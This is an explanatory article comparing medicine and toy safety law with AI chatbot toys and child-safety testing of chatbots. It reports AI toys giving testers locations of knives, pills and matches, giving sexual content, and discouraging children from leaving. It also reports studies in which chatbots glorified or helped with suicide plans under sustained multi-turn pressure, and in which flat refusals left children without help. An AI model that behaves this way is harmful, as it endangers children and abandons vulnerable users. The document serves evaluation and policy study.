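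The EU combined the requirement and the reward in its Paediatric Regulation of 2006. A company must agree with the European Medicines Agency on a plan for studying the drug in children, and normally has to produce the results before applying to sell the drug, unless the agency has waived or postponed the studies. If the company completes the plan, it can get six months added to its patent protection. In a ten-year review, the European Commission reported that the share of clinical trials including children rose from 8.25% in 2007 to 12.4% in 2016. The Regulation probably explains part of that rise, but US law was also pushing the same multinational companies to test drugs in children.

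By September 2025, the two US laws had led to more than 1,335 changes to drug labelling, according to Deshmukh. Fewer medicines were involved, because FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* counts a drug twice if it gains information about older children one year and younger children later. The changes include new doses, new approvals, and warnings that a drug doesn't work in children or isn't safe for them. At the 2025 meeting, FDA's head of paediatric therapeutics, Dionna Green, credited the compulsory law with far more of the changes than the voluntary scheme.

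### Required studies that arrive late

The studies are compulsory but still run late. The FDA often lets a company postpone them until after it has approved the drug for adults, so that adults don't have to wait for it. By then the company is earning money from the drug, and families have less reason to enrol a child in a trial when a doctor can prescribe it.

McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, tracked the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2023. The FDA required companies to study about a third of them in children. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies had completed only 24.3% by the original deadline and 55% in total. Companies should have finished all the studies for 90.4% of the drugs within ten years of approval, but by then only an estimated 52.8% of the drugs had any new information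 about children on the label.

Findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took longest to reach the label, at an average of 8.3 years, compared with 5.7 years for new approvals for children. Only seven drugs had such findings, so the gap could be partly due to chance. Still, doctors could go on prescribing those drugs to children for years without that information.

Until this year, FDA could not fine a company for being late with a required paediatric study. It could publish a letter of complaint and, in theory, go to court to have the drug seized, but it could not withdraw the drug's approval for that reason. Deshmukh's team examined the letters FDA sent from 2015 to 2023 and found that nearly half of the studies concerned were still delayed. Nine companies had never replied. Under a law signed on February 3, 2026, FDA can seek penalties if a company has not made a diligent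 effort to meet the requirement, but it still cannot withdraw the approval. Karst, who writes about FDA law, points out that paediatric studies can be expensive enough to make a profitable drug unprofitable. The obligation ends if the company takes the drug off the market, so patients could lose a useful medicine.

In *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2024) combined 45 studies of children in hospital and found that 56% of prescriptions were off-label or for unlicensed drugs. In the review *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, the share ranged from 3.3% of prescriptions outside hospitals in Italy to 94% in newborn intensive care in Ireland. Off-label use isn't necessarily unsafe, and doctors often have long experience with the drug. But a parent can learn little from a medicine's approval for adults about whether anyone has tested it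 in children.

Risks to children can go unnoticed in the meantime, as happened with antidepressants. The newer kinds had been on sale to adults since the late 1980s. In 2004 the FDA combined the results of 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drug, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA ordered its most prominent type of warning, and prescriptions to young people fell. Researchers still argue about whether the warning prevented more harm than it caused by leaving depression untreated.

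### How a toy reaches the shop

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which required independent laboratories to test toys. The Act also made ASTM F963, a voluntary toy standard, mandatory. Committees of manufacturers, laboratories, consumer advocates and officials write the standard at ASTM International, a private body. When they revise it, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can accept or reject the new version. CPSC's *Safety Standard Mandating ASTM F963 for Toys* (2024) adopted the 2023 edition.

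The maker or importer first works out which parts of the standard apply to the toy. A plain wooden block needs fewer tests than a doll with batteries. The company then sends samples to one of more than 600 laboratories that the commission has accepted, according to CPSC's *Third Party Testing*. The laboratory measures lead and phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic). For toys meant for children under three, the laboratory also drops, twists and pulls the sample. The toy fails if it, or any piece that has come off, fits inside a cylinder roughly the width of a small child's throat, because a child could choke on it.

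If a toy passes the laboratory's tests, the maker or importer writes and signs a Children's Product Certificate based on the results, as CPSC's *FAQs* explain. The commission does not issue a licence and normally sees nothing before the toy goes on sale, although since July 2026 importers of most regulated products have had to file their certificates electronically with US customs. The company must have the toy retested after any change that could affect its compliance, and at regular intervals while production continues, usually at least once a year.

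These requirements apply to products designed mainly for children aged 12 or younger. According to CPSC's *Toy Safety*, a toy for teenagers needs neither an outside test nor a children's certificate. The requirement for independent testing therefore ends at 13, the usual minimum age for a chatbot.

The EU's rules cover toys for children under 14 but rely more on the maker. Under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, the maker assesses the toy's hazards and designs it to meet harmonised standards, European technical standards that regulators accept as meeting the law. If those standards cover all the relevant hazards, the maker can test the toy itself, keep the results on file, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. It needs an independent body to examine the toy only when no suitable standard exists or when it has not fully followed one. The CE mark therefore usually means that the maker has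 declared the toy safe, though many parents take it for official approval.

Regulation 2025/2509 will replace the directive on August 1, 2030. It bans more harmful chemicals and requires each toy to have a digital product passport, an electronic record that customs officers can check. Manufacturers can still certify their own toys where harmonised standards apply.

### Proof of benefit and known hazards

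A drug trial exposes hundreds or thousands of people to a medicine, partly to discover harms that nobody predicted. A laboratory tests a few samples of a toy for hazards that have already injured children, which takes days or weeks instead of years. Regulators accept serious side effects from a medicine if its benefit is large enough, so a medicine has to do some good. No one has to show that a toy makes a child happier or cleverer, and a toy that sheds small parts fails however much children like it.

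Testing for known hazards works well for most toys because their dangers are physical and similar from toy to toy. Neither toy-testing system was built to judge what a talking toy says. Even with ordinary toys, the committees add a new hazard to the standard only after it has hurt someone. In the mid-2000s, small, powerful magnets came loose from some building sets. If a child swallowed more than one, the magnets could attract each other through the walls of the bowel and tear it. ASTM added requirements for magnets in 2007, after at least one child had died.

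### Unsafe toys online, and recalls that few people answer

A standard also doesn't protect children from toys whose sellers ignore it. In early 2024 Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought 19 toys on the online marketplace Temu. None fully complied with EU rules, and 18 posed a real safety risk. The sample was tiny and the association's members compete with the sellers, so the result can't be generalized to all toys sold online. But enforcement is hard when a small seller on another continent posts a toy straight to a family, because authorities may have nobody they can fine if the toy's certificate is false or missing.

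Once a dangerous toy is in people's homes, it is hard to get back. US companies must tell the commission promptly when they learn that a product may be dangerous, and they usually negotiate a recall with it and offer a refund, repair or replacement. At a workshop in 2017 the commission reported that about 65% of recalled products overall had been returned, repaired or destroyed in response to the recall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already owned. The figures cover all consumer products, not just toys, and some owners will have thrown a cheap toy away without telling anyone.

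Drug recalls have some advantages, since pharmacies keep records and can stop selling a product within hours. FDA cannot order a recall of most medicines, but companies nearly always agree when it asks for one. It can also have stock seized or withdraw a drug's approval. The 1937 recall of Massengill's elixir recovered more than 97% of the product, though it took almost every inspector FDA had, and much of the liquid had not yet reached patients.

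The table applies the five comparison questions to the US medicine system and to both toy systems.

| Question | Medicines (US) | Toys (US) | Toys (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove safety? | The company that wants to sell the drug | The maker or importer | The maker |
| To what standard? | Strong evidence that the drug works, with benefits that outweigh its risks for a stated use | Published limits and tests for known hazards, mainly in ASTM F963 | Legal safety requirements, usually met through harmonised standards |
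| Who does the testing? | The company runs or pays for the trials, and FDA reviews the data | An independent laboratory that CPSC has accepted and the company pays | Usually the maker, or an independent body where standards don't cover the hazards |
| What triggers a new test? | A new ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of giving the drug | A change that could affect compliance, plus regular retests | A change to the design or to the standards |
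| What follows failure? | No approval, or after sale a warning, recall, seizure or withdrawal of approval. Late paediatric studies can bring a public letter and, since February 2026, penalties. | No legal sale, or after sale a recall and possible penalties | No legal sale, or after sale a recall, an alert to other EU countries and national penalties |

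## AI toys and the gap in toy safety law

AI toys are a direct test of whether toy law can govern what a chatbot tells a child, and so far it can't. Before a company sells a teddy bear with a chatbot inside for toddlers in the United States, an independent laboratory has to check that a child can't pull off its eyes and choke on them, but nobody has to check what the bear says.

### From the child's voice to the toy's reply

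Older talking dolls play recorded lines, and a tester can listen to all of them in a few minutes. A chatbot toy has no fixed list of lines. Its microphone picks up the child's voice, and software on the operator's server turns the sound into text. The toy then produces a reply as any other chatbot would, often using another company's model, and more software turns the reply into speech.

AI toys that rely on speech recognition can mishear a child, a failure that typed chatbots don't have. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) describes a study in which University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the software misheard. The toy called itself a happy little bot and invited the child to pick another subject, a reply that a content filter would not have flagged.

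The operator can also replace the model remotely after the toy is sold, so a toy that passed every laboratory test could later talk quite differently. US law requires a retest after some other changes, but a new model doesn't trigger one because the toy standard sets no requirements for conversation.

An AI company may not know that its model is being used in a toy. In March 2026, the US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group that has reported on dangerous toys for forty years, found more than 20 children's toys running on ChatGPT despite OpenAI's policies on children (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). PIRG's researchers also built their own teddy bear chatbot in 15 minutes. The big AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card.

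### The Kumma bear

PIRG first included AI toys in its annual report in November 2025. The worst of the four it examined was Kumma, a $99 bear from the Chinese start-up FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma's safeguards worked at first but broke down as conversations went on. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, the bear told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. It also discussed sexual subjects at length. PIRG's report, quoted by FlowingData (2025), adds that Kumma introduced sexual ideas the testers had not raised, and that two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving, much as companion apps do.

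FoloToy withdrew Kumma and ran a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company for breaking its rules. The bear was back on sale within weeks. Hinduja reports that by then it no longer explained how to start a fire or took part in sexual conversations. When PIRG tested Kumma again for its 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

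Adults steer the conversation in these tests, so the tests show what a toy can say, not how often a child would hear it. A four-year-old is unlikely to ask a toy about sex but may well ask about matches. FoloToy alone decided to put Kumma back on sale, because no outside body had to approve the repaired version. The only independent evidence that the repair worked comes from a charity that chose to buy the bear again and retest it.

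### Tests in autumn 2026

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and two of them failed in much the way Kumma had. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave testers a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find several household dangers. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation continued.

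PIRG had already caught the same Alilo bunny giving sexual replies in December 2025. Futurism reported that the toy purportedly ran on GPT-4o mini at the time. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed" review, but the bunny failed again eleven months later.

NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys in November, and TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) lists the results. The Contixo Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, gave graphic descriptions of historical atrocities when testers asked about them. The Smile Leizi companion kept switching from English to Mandarin for no apparent reason, and Fitkol's B.B. Hue rabbit, sold as an educational toy, misspelled "apple". The last two results are not safety failures in the usual sense, but a company whose educational toy misspells "apple" has probably not spent much time testing how it handles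 hour-long conversations about knives.

In Britain, the BBC asked an AI teddy bear how babies are made. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* reports that the bear answered "I can't help with killing you", and describes the toy as talking about suicide. That description seems too strong, because the software apparently transcribed the question incorrectly and then refused the resulting request. Although the refusal worked as intended, it would still have frightened a three-year-old.

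*UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a more serious failure, reported by the parent-led campaign Set@16. A plush bunny sold on Amazon and eBay for ages three and up gave sexualised replies to a child's innocent questions. The government said it was "urgently investigating". Amazon removed the toy, but Set@16 says it was back on sale after only about 48 hours. The group wants such toys off the market and chose which replies to publish, so its test, like PIRG's, is evidence that the failure happens but doesn't show how often.

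Daily Voice and TechSpot name the toys in the American tests but not the versions of the AI models the toys used. A parent who reads that a toy passed or failed therefore can't tell whether the result still applies to the one at home.

### What toy standards test, and what they leave out

The American and European standards cover physical dangers such as choking, toxic chemicals, and batteries that could overheat or that a child could reach and swallow. The US standard also limits how loud a toy may be. Neither standard includes a test of what the toy says, whether it discourages a child from putting it down, or whether it responds sensibly to a child who is upset.

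Some of the hazards missing from toy safety law would be hard to fix with better filters. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated AI toys an "Unacceptable" risk in January after testing Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Common Sense Media objected to the data the toys collect and the attachment they encourage, as well as to their replies. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Curio Grok rocket and the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, and the Ropet toy took photos of a tester even in a "Minor Mode" that the company says prevents this.

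A test for small parts gives nearly the same result every time, but a chatbot's replies vary, and it may fail only after an hour of conversation. To add a conversation test, a standards committee would have to decide how long testers talk to the toy, what they say and how many bad replies count as a failure.

The EU's Regulation 2025/2509, which applies from August 2030, goes further by requiring makers to consider children's mental health in the safety assessment they carry out before selling a toy, including the effects of digitally connected toys. This gives European authorities a legal basis for objecting to a toy's conversation, which American toy testing lacks. It is much less clear how a maker would meet the requirement, because researchers have barely studied how chatbots affect young children. Without a harmonised standard for conversation, a chatbot toy would probably need to be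 examined by an independent body, which would have no agreed test to run. Britain is outside the new regulation and is still consulting on its own rules, TechRadar reports.

### California, New York and the call for a British ban

Some American lawmakers have restricted AI toys without waiting for a standard. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 867, which places a moratorium on the toys, passed the California Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1, and the governor signed it on September 10, 2026. According to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Padilla's office, the pause should give the state time to update toy laws written for hazards such as toxic substances and choking. The California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California opposed the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York followed in November with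 a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, 2026).

In Britain, 52 MPs and peers led by Baroness Finlay signed a letter that campaigners delivered to Downing Street on November 20. They asked the Business Secretary to use existing powers to keep children's chatbot toys off the market until they are proven safe. Three days later, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to do much the same voluntarily. By early December, Amazon had removed most AI toys from its site. It now requires brands to get its approval before selling them. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that eBay had not done the same.

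| | California | New York | UK letter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force from January 2027 | Law, in force from late February 2027 | A request to ministers | Company policy |
| Toys covered | Toys for under-16s that include a companion chatbot | Toys with a built-in AI chatbot | AI chatbot toys for children | AI-enabled toys |
| When sales can resume | January 1, 2031 | After five years | When the toys are proven safe | When Amazon approves the brand |
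| Penalty | Lawsuits by people harmed | Up to $15,000 a day per violation | Not specified | Removal from the site |

Amazon's policy is the closest AI toys have come to pre-market approval in the United States, though Amazon is a retailer, not a regulator. The policy calls for content filtering, parental controls and a way for parents to delete a child's data. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay complained that it was unclear how the approvals would work.

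California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions". A maker might argue that a toy bear that doesn't remember earlier chats falls outside that definition, and a court would have to decide. The law also leaves the same chatbot legal on a tablet, because a tablet isn't a toy.

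### Would scrutiny or labels work better than a ban?

Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued against SB 867 shortly before it passed. His main objection is that researchers know very little about AI toys and a ban will keep it that way. Researchers can see how a child reacts to a toy in an afternoon at a laboratory, but they can learn how a year of ordinary use affects her only while families have the toys at home.

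He is right that a year-long study would become harder, but I would not put it as strongly as he does.

SB 867 bans making and selling the toys but doesn't ban owning or studying them, and most other states still allow their sale. Unrestricted sales hadn't produced much evidence either, because nobody required the companies to study the children who used their products.

Another weakness of the California law, SB 867, is that it gives toy makers no equivalent of drug trials. A drug company can give an unapproved medicine to volunteers in supervised trials, and must do so to win approval. SB 867's ban ends on a fixed date whatever anyone has learned by then, so a toy company gains little by paying for a study. New York's bill does provide for state officials to study the toys' risks and benefits, according to LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A11144* (2026). The British MPs and peers' proposal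 would give companies a stronger reason to produce evidence, because sales could resume once the toys were proven safe, but someone would first have to define what counts as proof.

Hinduja also argues that public scrutiny already works, citing Kumma, and the 2026 retest supports him on that toy. But the same group exposed Alilo's bunny just as publicly, and the bunny failed again. Scrutiny seems to work when a company cares about its reputation or its model supplier cuts it off. It also reaches few products. PIRG and NBC News tested ten toys between them in autumn 2026, while the coalition that wrote to Amazon counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site alone.

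His complaint that a ban treats careful and careless companies alike is harder to answer. California will probably ban Kumma, which now does well in PIRG's tests, along with the Alilo bunny. He also says that a child who can't have an AI bear may use a chatbot on a phone or tablet, with less supervision. That is plausible for a ten-year-old but less so for a three-year-old, who mostly uses the devices adults hand her. The Cambridge researchers preferred enforceable standards, tests with children before release and clear labels, which would let the better toys stay on sale.

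The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would leave more to parents. It argued during the 2025 holiday season that strict federal rules would slow innovation and lock in current ideas about childhood. It favours age ratings like those for video games, independent testing laboratories and voluntary standards. It also points to possible benefits, citing a long-term study in which a social robot's responsiveness helped preschoolers learn language. That robot was built for storytelling and language practice, so the study is weak evidence about a $99 bear running a general-purpose model.

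Labels would cost little and wouldn't take good toys off the market, but parents can rely on them only if they are accurate. Many of the Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. A rating would also go out of date whenever the operator changed the model. Cato itself says that children don't reliably separate fantasy from reality until they are about seven or eight, so a young child can't be counted on to doubt what a mislabeled toy tells her. Cato names Fairplay and PIRG among the groups that could set voluntary standards. Fairplay has since asked shops to stop selling the toys until independent tests show that they are safe, and PIRG welcomed Amazon's decision to remove them.

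## How a chatbot is tested for child safety

Toy standards include no conversation test, but researchers and campaigners have built several for chatbots. In these tests, someone talks to the chatbot as a child might, and someone else judges whether its replies are acceptable. The result depends heavily on who plays the child and who judges, and finding no unacceptable replies means little unless the test was very large.

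### From a definition of harm to a failure rate

Testers first define which replies are harmful, and for what ages. A label such as "self-harm" is too vague to score, so they break it into specific behaviours. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits 13 categories of harm into 135 behaviours, including dismissing a user's feelings as trivial.

Next, the testers need the child's side of the conversation. The simplest method is to send one message and score the reply. In a simulated-minor test, an adult or a program plays a child of a stated age, often over many turns. If a program plays the child, the testers give a second model a character with an age, a set of troubles and a way of speaking, and let the two models talk.

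Testers can collect replies directly from the model, which is fast but leaves out the instructions, memory and filters the operator adds. Or they can use the finished app as a customer would, which is slower but closer to what a child sees.

Finally, experts read the conversations, or another model (the "judge") scores them against written definitions, and the testers report the share that failed. Careful testers also compare the judge's scores with people's. Percentage agreement is misleading when failures are rare, because a judge that labeled every reply safe would still agree with people nearly every time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

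### Six products in a suicidal crisis

Between May and July 2026, Liao, Lim and colleagues, mostly from a Singapore government agency, used this method on six products through their public apps and websites. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), they had a model play six characters, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy. Each character came in two versions, one with thoughts of suicide but no plan and one actively planning suicide, which clinicians treat as a different and more urgent situation.

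The team tested Character.AI with three of its personas, bringing the number of configurations to eight. It ran ten 20-turn conversations for every combination of configuration, character and stage, 960 in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked every reply for nine harmful and seven protective behaviours, and could mark several harmful behaviours in one reply.

| Product and version | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
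|---|---|
| Character.AI (PipQueak 2), "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI (PipQueak 2), "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI (PipQueak 2), "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika (default version, mid-2026) | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one harmful mark in nearly half of their conversations. But the products differed most when the character was planning suicide. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful marks per conversation and Grok's from 8.9 to 15.1, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations on companion apps, the chatbot glorified or normalised suicide, helped with the plan or gave information about methods. The companion apps referred the user to crisis help in 17.9% of planning conversations, compared with 96.7% for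 the general assistants.

Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations but still did about as badly as the companion apps. It would have passed a test that measured only whether a chatbot recognised a crisis.

The companion apps gave the two teenagers no special protection. The 13-year-old girl averaged 9.5 harmful marks when she had thoughts of suicide and 16.0 when she was planning it, and the 17-year-old boy averaged 11.6 and 18.3. On the general assistants, including Grok, she averaged 6.2 at both stages and he averaged 3.0 and 5.1. Character.AI had already banned minors from open-ended chat, so its results are relevant mainly to teenagers who get around the ban.

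The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The order within each group is less certain. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 had five or more harmful marks in 12 of 120 conversations and GPT-5.5 in 20 of 120, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The scoring is the weaker part of the study. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check the judge's marks on the conversations. On average, 90% to 95% of them agreed with each definition, but two rejected the one for "substituting professional care", which the team then revised. That behaviour accounts for about 30% of the companion apps' harmful marks at the planning stage. Dropping it would still leave them with about 13 marks per conversation, against about four for the general assistants, so the main finding would hold.

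The judge was also an OpenAI model scoring an OpenAI product, GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better, but the Singapore team acknowledges that a single judge could be biased and has not yet repeated the scoring with another company's model.

### Failures that appear only after several messages

*CompanionSafe*, by a separate team in China, tests models instead of finished apps. The researchers gave each of ten models a companion character to play and wrote 1,300 situations, each designed to provoke one harmful behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user under instructions to apply pressure, and Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge. The researchers ran each situation separately at four lengths.

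Across the ten models, the failure rate was 9.8% after one exchange, 19.7% after three, 25.1% after five and 28.1% after seven. Of the seven-exchange conversations that failed, only 16% failed in the first reply, so a single-message test would miss most of these failures.

Failure rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 1.2% of the time after one exchange and 5.4% after seven, compared with 23.0% and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. The failure rate of GPT-4o mini, the older model that reportedly powered Alilo's toy bunny in 2025, rose from 16.9% to 49.8%.

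CompanionSafe checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, against human annotators on 390 actual conversations. The two agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95. Agreement was lower, at 0.79, on the conversations that tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, where failures were rare.

The failure rate depended heavily on which model simulated the user. The researchers had four models play the user in the same 130 situations, against the same three chatbots. The overall failure rate was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers chose Gemini for the main experiment because it provoked the most failures. That is sensible for finding faults, but it means the 28% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users encounter them.

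The ranking also depends on how harm is defined. One of the 13 categories is "infidelity", in which a companion expresses love for someone other than the user. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of these situations, and those failures make up more than half of its total. For a 13-year-old user, the problem is surely that the chatbot is acting as a romantic partner at all. The simulated users ranged from schoolchildren to older adults, and the results are not broken down by age, so parents can't use the ranking as a guide to child safety.

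### Harmless-looking replies and harmful refusals

People who work with vulnerable children judge chatbot replies differently from many automated tests. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 American practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, in July and August 2025. Each practitioner reviewed two or three of 12 invented messages from young people in trouble, along with two real chatbot replies to each message. The researchers chose pairs of replies that differed in length, in whether they refused, or in whether they suggested finding help. The practitioners said whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or about the same.

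In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. The practitioners were appalled that a chatbot cheerfully suggested gifts and ignored the age gap. The reply contained no forbidden words, so a content filter would probably have let it through.

They also criticized refusals, which many safety tests count as successes. A child who has finally asked for help and gets a flat refusal may conclude there is no point in asking anyone. One practitioner called it "irresponsible" to leave a child with no follow-up. A company that trained its chatbot to score well on such a test could make the chatbot worse for these children.

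Some replies offered the right help in a form a child might not use. Several practitioners thought the replies were too long for children to read. One pointed out that a girl who believes she is in a loving relationship won't call a helpline with "sexual assault" in its name. The practitioners generally preferred the chatbot to ask a question before giving advice and then direct the child to a person who could help.

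The practitioners sometimes disagreed. When a chatbot told a child to talk to their mother, one endorsed the advice and another thought it could be very dangerous, because so much depends on the mother. Cha and colleagues interviewed the practitioners but did not calculate how often they agreed, so their findings can't be compared with the kappa of 0.95 in *CompanionSafe*. That kappa shows that a model and the annotators applied the same written definitions in the same way. It does not show whether the definitions were right, and even experienced professionals can disagree about that.

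The study used single messages, all the practitioners worked in the United States, and five of the six researchers had ties to Microsoft, which makes Copilot. Despite these limits, its objection to counting every refusal as a success is hard to dismiss. The Singapore team's list of protective behaviours, which includes listening without judgement and encouraging contact with other people, is a step towards scoring whether a reply helps.

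### The Youth AI Safety Institute

In Common Sense Media's risk assessments, staff and child-safety experts pose as teenagers. They set up accounts registered to a particular age, hold the conversations themselves and review the replies, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter*. The teenagers they play range "from curious to vulnerable to provocative". The testers rate each product against eight principles, such as keeping children safe and supporting human connection. The method is slow, and the organisation plans to develop repeatable automated tests.

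Common Sense Media launched the institute in May 2026 to expand this work, with a starting budget of $20 million a year, CNN reported. The institute also researches AI and young people with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Reed, who works for Common Sense Media, compares the institute to the American insurers' body that crash-tests cars. Reed describes its job as "evaluation, not regulation", and a bad rating has no legal effect.

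On its website this year, the institute rated Claude "moderate risk" in March. It gave its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", to Grok in January and to the AI features of Google Search in July.

In October the institute gave the same rating to ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI introduced on August 18 for users aged 13 to 17. The testers had run their prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August, and they ran them again on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. The assessment used more than 4,000 prompts. Few outside tests of chatbots include such a before-and-after comparison.

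ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. But the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that, after the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought it should have referred the user to crisis help. It also scored below the institute's 95% minimum on three of five severe harms. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no parent account received an alert.

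OpenAI disputes much of this. It says that many of the alert tests took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The testers received alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations and concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history. But those older accounts would also have had time to finish linking, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation equally well. Repeating the test on accounts that had been linked for a day or two would show which explanation is right.

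OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is less convincing. The company says its own, larger data show more crisis lines appearing for users under 18 over the same period. That could be true even if ChatGPT still failed to offer one in a quarter of the cases that called for it.

### Money from the companies under test

The institute's funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several wealthy individuals. The institute acknowledges that some funders make products it tests, but says that it alone controls its standards and published results. Common Sense Media has also worked with OpenAI on policy. In January 2026, the two organizations merged their rival California ballot measures on children's AI safety (Common Sense Media, 2026).

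OpenAI has funded the institute but has not so far received a favorable review from it. Anthropic, also a funder, received a better rating, "moderate". That rating has some independent support, because the Singapore team found the fewest harmful replies in a Claude model, although that model was too new for the institute to have tested in March.

Industry money also commonly funds the testing of toys and medicines. But a toy laboratory applies a standard that somebody else wrote, and a regulator has to accept the laboratory first. The Youth AI Safety Institute writes the standard, runs the test and decides the rating. A funder could benefit without any change to a published result if the institute hesitated over which product to test next or where to set a threshold, and outsiders would find that very hard to detect.

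Similar doubts extend beyond children's products. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

### What 1,000 clean conversations prove

If a company runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be well above zero, because a chatbot's replies vary and the test may have missed the bad ones.

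If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, each conversation would have a 99.7% chance of passing. The chance that all 1,000 would pass is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean result would be even less likely. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

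A rate of 3 in 1,000 sounds low, but over 10 million conversations of the same kind it would produce 30,000 failures.

To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 conversations (3 ÷ 0.00001) with no failures. If there were one failure, it would need about 474,000 conversations in total to support the same limit. That limit would still allow up to 100 failures in 10 million conversations.

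None of the tests described here comes close to 300,000 conversations. The Singapore team held 120 with each configuration, so even a perfect score would only have shown a failure rate below about 2.5%. *CompanionSafe* attempted 5,200 per model. A test of 300,000 conversations has to be automated, because a person who spent ten minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 28 years of full-time work. A product that just met the institute's 95% threshold for severe harms could fail 500,000 times in 10 million such conversations.

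The rule also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. A company that found no failures in 300,000 chats about homework would still know almost nothing about how its chatbot treats a 13-year-old in crisis. To support the same limit for her, it would need 300,000 conversations with users like her. *CompanionSafe* shows how a limit can fail to hold when the user changes. When GPT-4o mini played the user, GPT-5.6 Luna didn't fail once in about 130 conversations, which by the rule of three suggests a failure rate below 2.3%. When another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna played the user in the same situations, the failure rate was 6.9%.

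### Real children and updated products

Nobody knows which simulated user behaves most like a real child. Cha and colleagues point out that the invented messages in some child-safety tests read like prompts written by adults. Real conversations would be better, but researchers have little access to them. Studies that require a parent's consent tend to miss the children at highest risk, and children may hold back if they think an adult will read what they write. The institute bases some of its tests on text from teenagers' actual use of AI, but it concedes that a researcher with a test account "still isn't a teen living their life alongside the product".

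Test results also go out of date quickly. The Singapore team published its results for GPT-5.5 in October 2026, and that same month *CompanionSafe* already reported on GPT-5.6 Luna. Companion apps are harder to track because their operators often change the product without announcing a new version.

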